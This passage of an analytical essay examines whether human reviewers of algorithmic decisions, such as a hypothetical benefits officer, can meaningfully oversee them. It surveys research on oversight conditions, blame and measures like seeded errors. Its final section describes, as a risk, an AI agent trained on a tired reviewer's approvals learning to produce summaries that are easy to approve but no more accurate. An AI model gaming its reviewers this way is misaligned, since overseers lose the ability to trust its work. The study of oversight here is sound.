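An officer might open every file and try to reach her own view in the 4.2 minutes her agency allows. If she can change any recommendation and has completed a course on the system, she passes the test of authority and probably that of competence. Whether her review is meaningful then depends mainly on whether she can consider the relevant data in that time, and none of these laws specifies how much time a reviewer needs.

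A regulator would therefore have to work it out from the files. Four minutes may be enough to confirm that a payslip is missing. But if a typical claim takes 15 minutes to assess properly, 100 claims a day take 25 hours, and the agency needs nearly four officers. An agency that employs only one has made it impossible for her to review them all properly, whatever her job description says. This calculation seems a better test of meaningful involvement than the number of recommendations she overrides, which could be low because the algorithm is good.

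Authority can also be hard to use. Suppose the officer needs only one click to approve a stop, but has to write a page and get a supervisor's agreement to reject it. She has the formal power to change the outcome, but using it on ten claims could take the rest of her day. The Working Party required that reviewers have authority to change the decision, but did not say how much inconvenience is compatible with that authority. Once Article 26 applies, its requirement of necessary support gives a regulator a stronger basis for objecting to such a procedure.

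The agency could comply without hiring three more officers if a law authorised it to grant claims automatically. Suppose that 12 of the 100 recommendations are to stop payments and the rest are to pay. The officer could then review only those 12, spending 35 minutes on each. The claimants at risk of losing their income would get a real review, but she would no longer catch claims that the algorithm wrongly paid or underpaid, so the agency would need another way to find those errors.

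These laws give the officer no right to demand this arrangement or a smaller quota. They place duties on suppliers and organisations and give rights to the people judged. From December 2027 she could report her agency to the authority that enforces the AI Act, and EU whistleblower law would protect her from retaliation, but she would still have 100 claims to sign each day until the authority acted.

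## The objection that reviewers are given responsibility without power

Critics of human review have people like the benefits officer in mind. The law treats her as the person who decides 100 claims a day, but her agency controls almost everything that affects how well she can decide them. Many critics conclude that reviewers need more power. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that more power would be enough. He argues that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms even when they are free to overrule them, and that requiring human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable.

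### What a reviewer needs besides an override button

A reviewer's power has several parts, and an agency can grant one without the others. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" to mean that a person formally supervises a system but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. Such a reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. The table applies a similar list to the officer and adds a few details to the example.

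| What a reviewer needs | What the officer has | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the case and the system | The claimant's file and a score, with no reasons for the score | The agency and its supplier |
| Time | 4.2 minutes for each claim | The agency |
| Competence | A course on the software, but little recent practice in assessing claims from scratch | The agency, through the training and work it gives her |
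| Formal authority to override | The power to change any "stop" to a "pay" | The agency, within the law |
| Freedom from penalty for overriding | None: her manager reprimands officers who pay invalid claims | The agency |
| A say in whether to use the system | None | The director or a minister |

If an inspector asked the officer whether she could overrule the algorithm, she would truthfully say yes. But she doesn't know that the algorithm performs badly for people with irregular earnings, so she has no reason to look harder at their files. Her manager never hears about the valid claims that officers stop, so when she is unsure, it is safer for her to sign the stop, even if she thinks the claimant is probably entitled to the money.

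She could review individual claims well without any say in whether the agency uses the system. That power matters for faults that correcting individual claims cannot fix. If she corrects the same mistake about seasonal workers 40 times in March, she will have to keep correcting it in April unless someone with authority over the system acts on her findings.

### What an override costs

Suppose an override takes the officer 20 minutes, nearly all of it spent writing a justification. Five overrides take 100 minutes of her 420-minute day and leave 320 minutes for the other 95 claims, or about 3.4 minutes each. Ten overrides leave about 2.4 minutes for each of the other 90. Correcting 21 errors would take the whole day and leave no time to open the other 79 files.

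Each error she corrects leaves her less time to find the next one, and signing a doubtful stop saves her more than a quarter of an hour. Time pressure alone may lead her to override very few recommendations, and the agency could then cite her low override rate as evidence that the algorithm is accurate.

The officer set none of these terms. Her agency may have had an honest reason for them, since a written justification could discourage careless or prejudiced overrides. Green lists written justification and a supervisor's approval among the measures that some agencies already use and that researchers should evaluate. The trouble in this example is that only overriding takes extra work. The agency could ask for a sentence of reasons for every decision, or reduce her quota when she overrides. On a day with five overrides, it would have to let her leave about 19 claims for somebody else so that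 she still had 4.2 minutes for each claim she didn't override.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. To find official documents that require or recommend it in government, he searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, read academic and press coverage, and collected material on two disputed kinds of American risk assessment, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare. He found 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten about the risk assessments.

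Twenty of the policies, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. Green objects that these rules seldom apply, because a person already makes the final decision in most government uses that anger the public. Read literally, the rules also let an agency avoid the restriction by adding a token reviewer. Twelve of them let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision, but a claimant has to know about this right and use it when she has already lost her income.

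Fourteen documents, including the Canadian directive and all ten on risk assessments, stress that officials keep their discretion. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, told staff to override the computed risk where appropriate. Green replies that discretion is of little use to people who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and cites experiments in which people often kept bad recommendations and rejected good ones.

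The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. They include the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, the EU expert group's ethics guidelines, and a Washington State law on facial recognition. None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three elements in them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. He thinks each either fails to improve decisions or is very hard to achieve. Judges can already disagree with risk scores. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. And people tend to give extra weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, even if they don't follow its advice. An officer who has just seen a high fraud score may find a gap in someone's payslips suspicious and give less weight to a hospital letter.

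The counts describe only the documents Green collected, which were not a random sample of the world's policies. Nearly a quarter concern tools that he chose because they were controversial. The grouping also makes the GDPR look weaker than it is, because the law is among the 20 documents, while the guidelines that rule out token reviewers are among the seven. Green's more damaging findings are that policymakers rarely cited evidence that human oversight works, and that no policy he examined required an agency to test how people and an algorithm perform together before using the algorithm.

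### The argument step by step

Green describes two flaws in these policies. People cannot do what the policies ask of them, and the policies therefore lend legitimacy to systems that governments should not be using. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Governments permit algorithms in serious decisions on the condition that a person oversees them. This is an empirical claim, and the survey supports it.
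2. People cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors, correct its biases or supply the individual judgement it lacks. This is also empirical, and it rests on experiments and on studies of courts and police.
3. The condition therefore does not protect the people whom the decisions affect.
4. The condition still reassures lawmakers and the public, and it moves blame from agency leaders and suppliers to front-line staff. This is a third empirical claim, for which Green relies mainly on examples.
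5. Nobody should justify a system by pointing to a safeguard without evidence that the safeguard works, and the people who choose a system should answer for it. This is a moral claim.
6. Lawmakers should therefore stop relying on human oversight as protection against harmful algorithms.

The claim about reassurance has the least support. Green describes Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. He also describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that the police chief blamed on his own investigators. These examples show officials and companies using the reviewer as a defence, but not that anyone would have abandoned the system without a reviewer, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that.

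An agency might also dispute the moral claim. Before it bought the algorithm, nobody asked it to prove that its officers decided claims well, so it could call the new demand for evidence one-sided. But the agency is now proposing a change and citing the officer's oversight as a reason to allow it, so it seems fair to ask whether that reason is true.

Green attributes the problem of legitimacy to people's inability to oversee algorithms, but he acknowledges that part of it would remain even if people were very good at oversight. If reviewers caught all of a facial recognition system's false matches, the police could still use the system to watch people who had done nothing wrong, and critics would find it harder to argue for a ban. This part of his case depends on the view that some uses of algorithms are unjust however accurate they are, and needs no experiments to support it. Someone who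 thinks a particular use is legitimate would welcome the confidence that effective review adds.

Green's position therefore differs from the complaint that reviewers need more power. He thinks officials often have real power to override the algorithm and use it badly. If he is right, protecting the officer from her manager might lead her to reject more of the algorithm's good recommendations as well as its bad ones. However, most of the evidence he cites concerns authority, explanations and training. He says little about reviewers who have plenty of time and nothing to fear from disagreeing, so his evidence is weaker against a proposal to give the officer 15 minutes for each claim.

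He also objects to guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. He argues that officials who distrust an algorithm enough to want people to overrule it regularly should improve it or stop using it. This is persuasive when the errors have a common cause, such as a threshold that is too low, but less so when a claimant missed a deadline because she was in hospital. No agency can list every good excuse in advance, so an algorithm that needs an officer for such cases isn't necessarily a bad one.

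### A risk score that may inform a sentence but not determine it

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing. He identifies two worries behind the ruling and argues that a judge's discretion resolves neither.

The court worried that the scores could be wrong or biased, so it required written warnings and relied on judges to depart from a score where necessary. But the court also praised risk assessments for being reliable, which gives judges conflicting guidance. A judge who reads the warnings learns that some scores are wrong, but not whether this defendant's score is one of them.

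The court was also concerned about due process, the right to a fair procedure. It held that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless". Green sees a contradiction in this, because risk scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences, and judges have no reason to look at scores that may not change any.

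The court has a possible defence, because "determine" can mean "decide alone". Suppose a judge is undecided between probation and a short prison term. The defendant has a steady job and a supportive family, and a low score persuades the judge to choose probation. The score changed the sentence but did not decide it alone. If the court meant only that no sentence should rest on a score alone, there is no contradiction. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the court's reason for upholding Loomis's sentence, which was that the score had made no difference to it.

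Either reading also faces a practical difficulty. Green cites evidence that people often fail to notice how much a recommendation has influenced them, so a judge who says she would have passed the same sentence without one may be sincere but mistaken.

*Loomis* helps separate Green's objection from the complaint about power. A sentencing judge has far more authority than the benefits officer and does not need a supervisor's approval to disagree with a score. Green still thinks the court was wrong to rely on her oversight. In his view, the court would not have allowed COMPAS without human oversight, and it had very little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

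### People who are liable but not in control

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if it is essentially automatic and people only rubber-stamp its results. When the law treats the reviewer of such a system as the decision-maker, the rules for automated decisions may not apply, and she can be liable for choices that the machine effectively made.

One of Wagner's examples is the use of airline booking records, sometimes combined with social media data, to pick out passengers for the police to search. An officer can in theory ignore the suggestion, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely, partly because the police use each search to test whether the system's predictions are right. If the search is a mistake, the officer is personally liable, while no comparable rule makes the software's developers liable for its errors.

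Wagner's evidence for this is fairly thin. He bases his account of how officers behave and of the law in Europe partly on conversations with people who know these systems. He also cites an estimate that EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That figure describes ordinary border checks, and he infers that guards would not have much longer to assess an algorithm's suggestion.

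The example does show another way in which a reviewer can have one kind of power without another. Some of the police can adjust the algorithm, for instance by adding whether a passenger paid for the ticket in cash, but they have little choice about an individual search. The benefits officer can change any individual recommendation but has no say over the system.

Wagner makes a similar point about cars that partly drive themselves. Research he cites found that drivers take about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A driver who has three seconds to prevent a crash can therefore do little, though she can still be blamed if the car crashes. Wagner suggests that her presence serves mainly to reassure the public and to ensure that someone is liable.

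Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. An arrangement is suspect if the reviewer has little time, poor qualifications, little support or incomplete information, if she has to adapt to the system instead of the system serving her, if she rarely disagrees with it, or if she bears a lot of the liability when it fails. Wagner includes liability because an organisation may have put the reviewer there to absorb it. But surgeons also bear a lot of liability and have real control over what they do, so a mismatch between liability and control is a better warning sign than liability alone.

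The disagreement criterion is also doubtful, since a careful officer would rarely disagree with a very accurate algorithm. If the officer disagreed often, Green would say that the algorithm needs repair.

Wagner thinks the law too often treats fault as belonging to either the person or the machine, when both contributed to the decision. He prefers the model in a 2014 EU aviation regulation, which calls for a "just culture" where organisations do not punish front-line staff for mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but can still punish gross negligence. A benefits agency that did the same might learn more about its algorithm, because an officer could report, without risking her job, that she had signed off on wrongly stopping someone's benefits.

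### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can end up bearing the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Her first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of water, which triggered an automatic shutdown. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third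 of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators had made serious mistakes. But the designers of the control room had left out information the operators needed, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe and kept the reactor running.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the aircraft's computers handed control to the pilots. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, causing a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot did lower the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, so the right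 action seemed wrong. The plane crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. A typical CNN report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated planes. Bainbridge thought this kind of work would make operators lose the skill they needed in an emergency.

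Elish concludes that the operators at Three Mile Island had too little information and authority to correct the problem, while the pilots had enough information but were poorly placed to act on it. That is a reason to give reviewers more power, but Three Mile Island also gives some support to Green, because the operators made the accident worse by manually overriding an automatic safety system. The power to override a system can do more harm than good if the person using it has the wrong information.

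Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, software faults caused the Therac-25, the radiation machine that Kroll and colleagues discuss, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one. By then, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish concludes that misplaced blame is most likely just after a highly publicised accident.

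In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver, whom a video showed looking down before the crash. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving.

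On this account, the benefits officer is less exposed to blame than a pilot or a safety driver. Wrongly stopped benefits usually come to light slowly, through appeals, and there is no video of the mistake. The greater risk to her is probably inside the agency, where a manager who has to explain a complaint can quickly find her name on the decision.

Elish's cases show that misplaced blame happens, but not how often, because she chose them to illustrate the idea. She writes mainly about how the American public and press assign blame, which may differ from what a court would decide. She is not arguing against automation, and she notes that it has made flying much safer overall.

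### Humanwashing

An agency that can answer critics by mentioning its reviewer has a reason to mention her often. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. "Humanwashing" means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks.

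They trace part of the problem to the word "loop". In control engineering, a sensor sends information to a controller, which sends an instruction back to the machine, and a person who supervises this circuit is literally in a loop. When an algorithm recommends stopping a benefit, no comparable instruction goes back to the source of the information. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means telling her what is going on. An agency could therefore say that a person is in the loop when she only receives copies of the decisions.

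Laws can encourage companies to be vague about what human reviewers do. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role. Wilson and colleagues say this gave companies an incentive to claim that a person was involved without explaining what that person did.

They recommend asking whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect her involvement is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. If the agency said its officer prevented wrongful stops, for example, a journalist could ask how many she prevented last year.

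These are good questions, but an agency that cannot answer them has not necessarily misled anyone. It may sincerely believe that its officer catches errors, even though it has never checked. Wilson and colleagues make a conceptual argument. They plan to study reviewers at work, but they do not document how often organisations use the phrase deceptively.

### Whether the objection reaches the original frameworks

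This objection largely does not apply to Mittelstadt and colleagues' 2016 paper mapping the ethics of algorithms. They never proposed that a person should check every output, and they already warned that oversight can fail for technical or practical reasons. Much of what Wagner says about reviewers develops that warning.

The objection also mostly doesn't apply to AI4People's principle of autonomy, which concerns the director's choice to use the system. Green deliberately excludes that choice from the definition of human oversight. AI4People recommended audits, an ombudsperson and a supervisory agency, none of which depends on what one officer can do in 4.2 minutes.

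The 2018 paper is more vulnerable on legitimacy because it allows people to delegate decisions as long as they can take them back "in principle". A director could cite this power to reassure the public even if the agency had dismissed the staff it would need to assess claims without the algorithm. That reassurance would be as empty as the one Green criticises, although it would rely on the director rather than a reviewer.

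The objection applies more directly to the EU guidelines of 2019, because they offered a human in the loop as one way to achieve oversight. Green complains, as Metzinger also did, that the expert group relied on oversight to protect people's rights and left out red lines. But the guidelines were voluntary, and the objection is aimed mainly at the laws and court decisions that made a reviewer's presence a condition for using an algorithm.

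### Whether bad practice refutes the principle

Defenders of human review reasonably reply that an officer's work with 4.2 minutes for each claim is very little evidence of what she could do with 15. Similarly, if a hospital gives its nurses no time to wash their hands, the infections that follow are not evidence that hand-washing is useless.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes roughly this view. The EDPS (2025) accepts that adding a human reviewer does not ensure better outcomes and says that human review should not be used to deflect accountability. But it attributes many failures to inadequate implementation or a lack of control over the system. Wagner also ends by defending human review, provided that reviewers have real discretion and the conditions to use it.

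Some proposals for better implementation still focus on the individual reviewer. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should set criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character. Competence and knowledge are clearly worth having, but character is a less promising remedy, because even a very conscientious officer would have 100 claims to review by the end of the day.

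The reply is strongest against critics who say reviewers lack power, since these critics already agree that a reviewer with enough power could do better. It is weaker against Green, who thinks review often fails even where officials are free to disagree. He does concede that better training and design would probably improve review somewhat, and that how much is an open question. The remaining disagreement is largely about who has to produce the evidence. Green wants everyone to assume that review doesn't work until an agency shows that it does.

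A defender of review might add that it can show claimants respect even if it makes decisions no more accurate. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers reasons for the right in Article 22 ranging from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". That is too sweeping a verdict on what review could achieve, but review as agencies often practise it would fail on dignity too, because an officer who never speaks to the claimant and has no time to read her letter has not given her a hearing.

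The harder problem for defenders is that the bad implementation may be predictable. Reviewing all 100 claims properly would take nearly four officers. If the agency employed that many before it bought the algorithm, it would pay the same salaries and also pay for the software. An agency that wanted more accurate decisions might accept this, but one that bought the algorithm to meet a savings target would almost certainly cut review time instead, because the savings come from shorter reviews.

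Defenders can still keep their principle, but only if they include the conditions in it. If the rule is just that a person must review each decision, the agency has followed it, at 4.2 minutes a claim. The agency has broken the rule if it also requires that the reviewer have enough time to assess the claim herself and not suffer for disagreeing.

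## The case for giving reviewers real power

Reformers want to write those conditions into the rule. They accept much of the criticism of human review, but they think review usually fails because nobody has decided what the reviewer should do or given her the means to do it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old way of dividing work by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to an algorithm's weakness by adding a person, forgetting that the person and the machine change each other's work. An officer assessing claims alone might telephone a claimant whose payslips stop in June. With a score of 0.83 on her screen and four minutes for the claim, she may feel she already has her answer.

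The three authors, all law professors, disagree about algorithms. Crootof calls Price's view "techno-utopian", and he calls hers that of a "progress-hating monster". They take no joint position on which decisions people should delegate. But they agree that legislators who want a person involved should regulate the person and the machine as one system, and they cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successful examples.

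### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a person in the loop might have. The table applies each role to the benefits officer and adds something an inspector could check.

| Role | What the officer would do | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | How many wrong recommendations she changes |
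| Resilience | Keep claims moving when the system fails | Whether the office can assess claims with the system switched off |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Whether a claimant could dispute the reasons in her letter |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | Whether the officer hears from her before deciding |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Whether a forum can question the officer, and about what |
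| Stand-in | Represent human judgement | Very little, since her presence may be enough |
| Friction | Slow the process down | How long passes between a recommendation and a stop |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that a machine could do | Whether the agency still employs her |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system | Whether claimants can reach her |

If a law requires only that a person be involved, an agency can decide afterward what that person's role was. It can tell a court that the officer corrected no errors because her job was to talk to claimants, then tell claimants who cannot reach her that her job was to correct errors. An inspector would not know which figures to ask for, and an agency that wanted to comply would not know what to provide.

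Correcting errors and hearing claimants also draw on the same limited time. A ten-minute telephone call may give a claimant a proper hearing, but it takes up the time the officer has for more than two other claims. A legislator who wants her to do both therefore has to require that she be given enough time for both.

Giving reviewers a specific role does not ensure that they can perform it. Green could agree that "catch wrongful stops" is a better instruction than "be involved" and still doubt that officers can follow it. But with the more specific instruction, an inspector could find out whether he was right about this office.

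### Four conditions for effective oversight

Suppose the law does say that the reviewer's role is to protect claimants from harm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that she is effective in that role if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means the officer can affect the risk in question. She can prevent a single wrongful stop, but she cannot change a threshold that is too low. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the reviewer can override the output and report problems to the supplier. By that standard, the officer needs someone who will act on her reports about seasonal workers. If her reports go to an inbox that nobody reads, she has only a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work.

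A reviewer has epistemic access when she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, but she may need to know things that are in neither the file nor the software manual. For example, an officer who doesn't know that some fruit pickers are paid by the crate may mistake their uneven payslips for a sign of fraud.

A person has self-control if she can choose any of the options open to her and carry it out. This includes keeping her attention on the work, so an exhausting or very dull job can deprive even a conscientious person of self-control. On her 85th claim of the day, the officer may intend to read the whole file but sign the recommendation without taking in the second page.

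Finally, she must want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Meeting the other three conditions could let a racist reviewer do more harm. The officer has no such motive, but her manager's reprimands give her a reason to care more about invalid payments than about wrongful stops. She also has to clear claims while overseeing the algorithm, and each wrongful stop she looks into leaves her further behind. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and job design research, designers may not be able to stop ill-intentioned people from overseeing badly, but satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

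This list helps diagnose what is wrong with a particular office. The officer who must spend 20 minutes writing up each override still has causal power on Sterz and colleagues' account, because they distinguish a pseudo-option from one that is real but unattractive. The writing requirement instead weakens her intention to override, because a reviewer who expects to have to justify an override in a report may decide against it, and a larger override button would not change that.

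They sum up their definition as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions", because they take the other three conditions to be what makes someone morally responsible. An agency therefore cannot fairly blame the officer for an error she could not have recognised. This is a principled answer to Elish's moral crumple zones, but reviewers may not entirely welcome it, because an officer who has 15 minutes, good information and nothing to fear, and who still signs a wrongful stop, has a much weaker excuse. She may share responsibility with the agency, which also had power and knowledge.

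Some evidence suggests that people feel this difference. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. This finding concerns how responsible people feel and doesn't show how many crashes a real choice would prevent.

The definition requires "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions without saying how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues reasonably argue that different systems call for different amounts of oversight, but a regulator would still have to decide how much is enough for each. The definition also does not refute Green. Someone who can see a risk, knows how to avert it, and is both able and motivated to do so will usually succeed, but Green questions whether reviewers can get the necessary knowledge at all. Sterz and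 colleagues describe the research on this as mixed.

### Control without a person at the button

Those four conditions concern the person overseeing the system. Philosophers have also asked when people control the whole system, including the parts that run without them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes "meaningful human control" as an idea intended to bridge responsibility gaps. The phrase became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, and in 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, which they called tracking and tracing.

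A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose benefits law accepts a hospital stay as an excuse for missing a deadline. A system with nowhere to record the excuse does not respond to that reason. If the agency changed the system to ask late claimants why they were late, and to hold their claims until they answered, the system would track the reason better, even if no officer took part at that stage.

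The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The agency's analyst may understand the algorithm but think its effects are the director's business, while the director may accept responsibility but have little idea how the algorithm behaves. Both are conscientious, but neither meets the condition until the director learns more or the analyst accepts more responsibility.

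A soldier who fires a missile whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the target, is in the loop, and the missile cannot fly without him. But replacing him with a switch would change nothing. An officer who signs every recommendation without reading it is in much the same position. On this account, having a person press the button is not enough for meaningful control, and it is not always necessary.

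It is hard to decide whose reasons should count. A low threshold responds well to the minister's wish to save money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, but people disagree about those too. For a benefits agency, the law on who qualifies is probably the best guide, since neither the minister nor the supplier can rewrite it alone.

### The Dagstuhl framework

An agency still has to turn these ideas into jobs and procedures. Gaube and colleagues' framework grew out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. In their definition, people assigned to oversight aim to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it.

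The framework separates the task from its oversight. In the benefits office, the task layer consists of assessing claims, the algorithm, the officer who uses it and the agency's rules. The oversight layer has its own task, people and organisation, and perhaps its own technology, such as a program that warns of a sudden rise in stops. The same person can have a role in both layers, as the officer does. If the agency wrote down the time available for each role, it would see that it had given her 4.2 minutes for both combined.

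People in the oversight layer monitor, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the result. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can monitor well only if the information is available, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. Suppose the officer doesn't realise that the algorithm treats seasonal workers badly. Her screen may not show claimants' occupations, it may show them on a page she never opens, or she may have noticed the pattern and concluded that seasonal workers often cheat. Training could correct that conclusion, but it couldn't supply information missing from her screen.

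Forms of oversight also differ in ambition. In a handover, people take control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires them to recognise bad outputs while the system appears to be working normally. The most demanding form is synergy, in which people and the system perform better together than either does alone. An agency that promises "human oversight" might mean only that its officers could assess claims by hand if the computers failed.

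The researchers tried a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other, which is useful to know before hiring begins. However, these exercises tested whether the template helps people plan, not whether organisations that use it do less harm.

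Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. It is unclear which signals overseers should see, how they can keep their expertise when a machine does most of the work, and how anyone could test whether an arrangement meets a legal requirement. Attackers may also target the oversight itself. If meaningful oversight of a system turns out to be impossible, someone has to decide what to do.

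### Measures an agency could take now

The agency does not have to wait for all the answers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, pairs several conditions for good review with something that an organisation can measure. He is writing about software security, but most of his conditions would also suit a benefits office. Together with the proposals of Sterz and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues, they suggest five measures:

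- Protected time. At 15 minutes a claim, the officer can review 28 claims in a seven-hour day. The agency would set her quota accordingly and check that she really spends that long on them.
- A judgement before the score. The officer records "pay" or "stop", with a short reason, before she sees the algorithm's answer. The score then cannot influence her first opinion, and the agency can see how often it changes her mind.
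- Seeded errors. The agency plants some wrong recommendations and counts how many she catches. Someone has to intercept those she misses before a real claimant loses money.
- Logged overrides. The agency records each override, the reason for it and what happened to the claim afterwards. If a separate check shows that six in every 100 recommendations are wrong and she overrides one, she is catching at most a sixth of the errors.
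- No penalty for dissent. The agency examines wrongful stops as closely as wrongful payments, and drops any target that rewards her for agreeing quickly.

Trials of such measures have had mixed results, and some have drawbacks even when they work. Making people think about a case first seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, as Sterz and colleagues note, but it also makes them like the system less.

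Seeded errors can mislead an agency that plants the wrong kind. Ghanem explains this with a formula from a 1985 model of software failures. Let b be the probability that the algorithm gets a particular claim wrong, and t the probability that the officer misses the error. Both vary from claim to claim. If chance alone links their failures on any given claim, the share of all claims on which an error gets past both of them is

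E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average over all claims. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the claims that are hard for the algorithm are also hard for the officer.

Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 claimants have regular earnings. The algorithm makes errors on 2% of their claims, or 160, and the officer misses 20% of those errors, or 32. The other 2,000 claimants have irregular earnings. The algorithm makes errors on 22% of their claims, or 440, and the officer misses 80% of those errors, or 352. In total, she misses 384 of 600 errors, or 64%.

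But if the agency planted its errors at random across all the claims, four-fifths would fall among people with regular earnings, whose claims she reviews well. She would miss only 32% of the planted errors, compared with 64% of the algorithm's real ones. Ghanem's measure of correlated failure is the ratio of the real-error rate to the planted-error rate, which is 2 here and would be 1 if her mistakes were unrelated to the algorithm's. The agency would believe that she catches 68% of errors when she catches only 36% of the algorithm's. To avoid this, it should also plant copies of the algorithm's past mistakes, including ones that claimants exposed on appeal.

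Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A manager could use the officer's results in her performance review, which would bring back the fear the agency was trying to remove. Measures can also lose their value once people work towards them. An officer who knows there are usually two planted errors a day may relax after finding two. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error might lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives her less reason to game the test than a reprimand would.

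### When the system takes many steps

All this assumes the officer reviews one recommendation per claim. Suppose the agency replaces its algorithm with an AI agent that reads the file, requests records from an employer, works out the entitlement, drafts the letter and stops the payment. The officer would still have to judge whether the result looks sensible, but also whether the agent requested the right records and summarized them accurately.

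Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to agents in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe how the officer's decline could affect the agent. If the supplier treats her approvals as successes in training, and she is tired and approves whatever reads smoothly, the training will reward smooth summaries. The next version may then be easier to approve without being more accurate, which would weaken her judgement further. This loop requires no bad intentions from anyone, but they present it as a risk and do not show it happening in a working office.

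Their proposals divide the work between those who build agents and those who use them. A developer could let the agent read files and draft letters but require approval before it stops a payment. The developer could also have the agent present each finished claim for review as a whole, instead of asking the officer to approve a dozen small steps. The agency could give her breaks, move her between tasks, and have her regularly assess some claims without the agent to maintain her skill.

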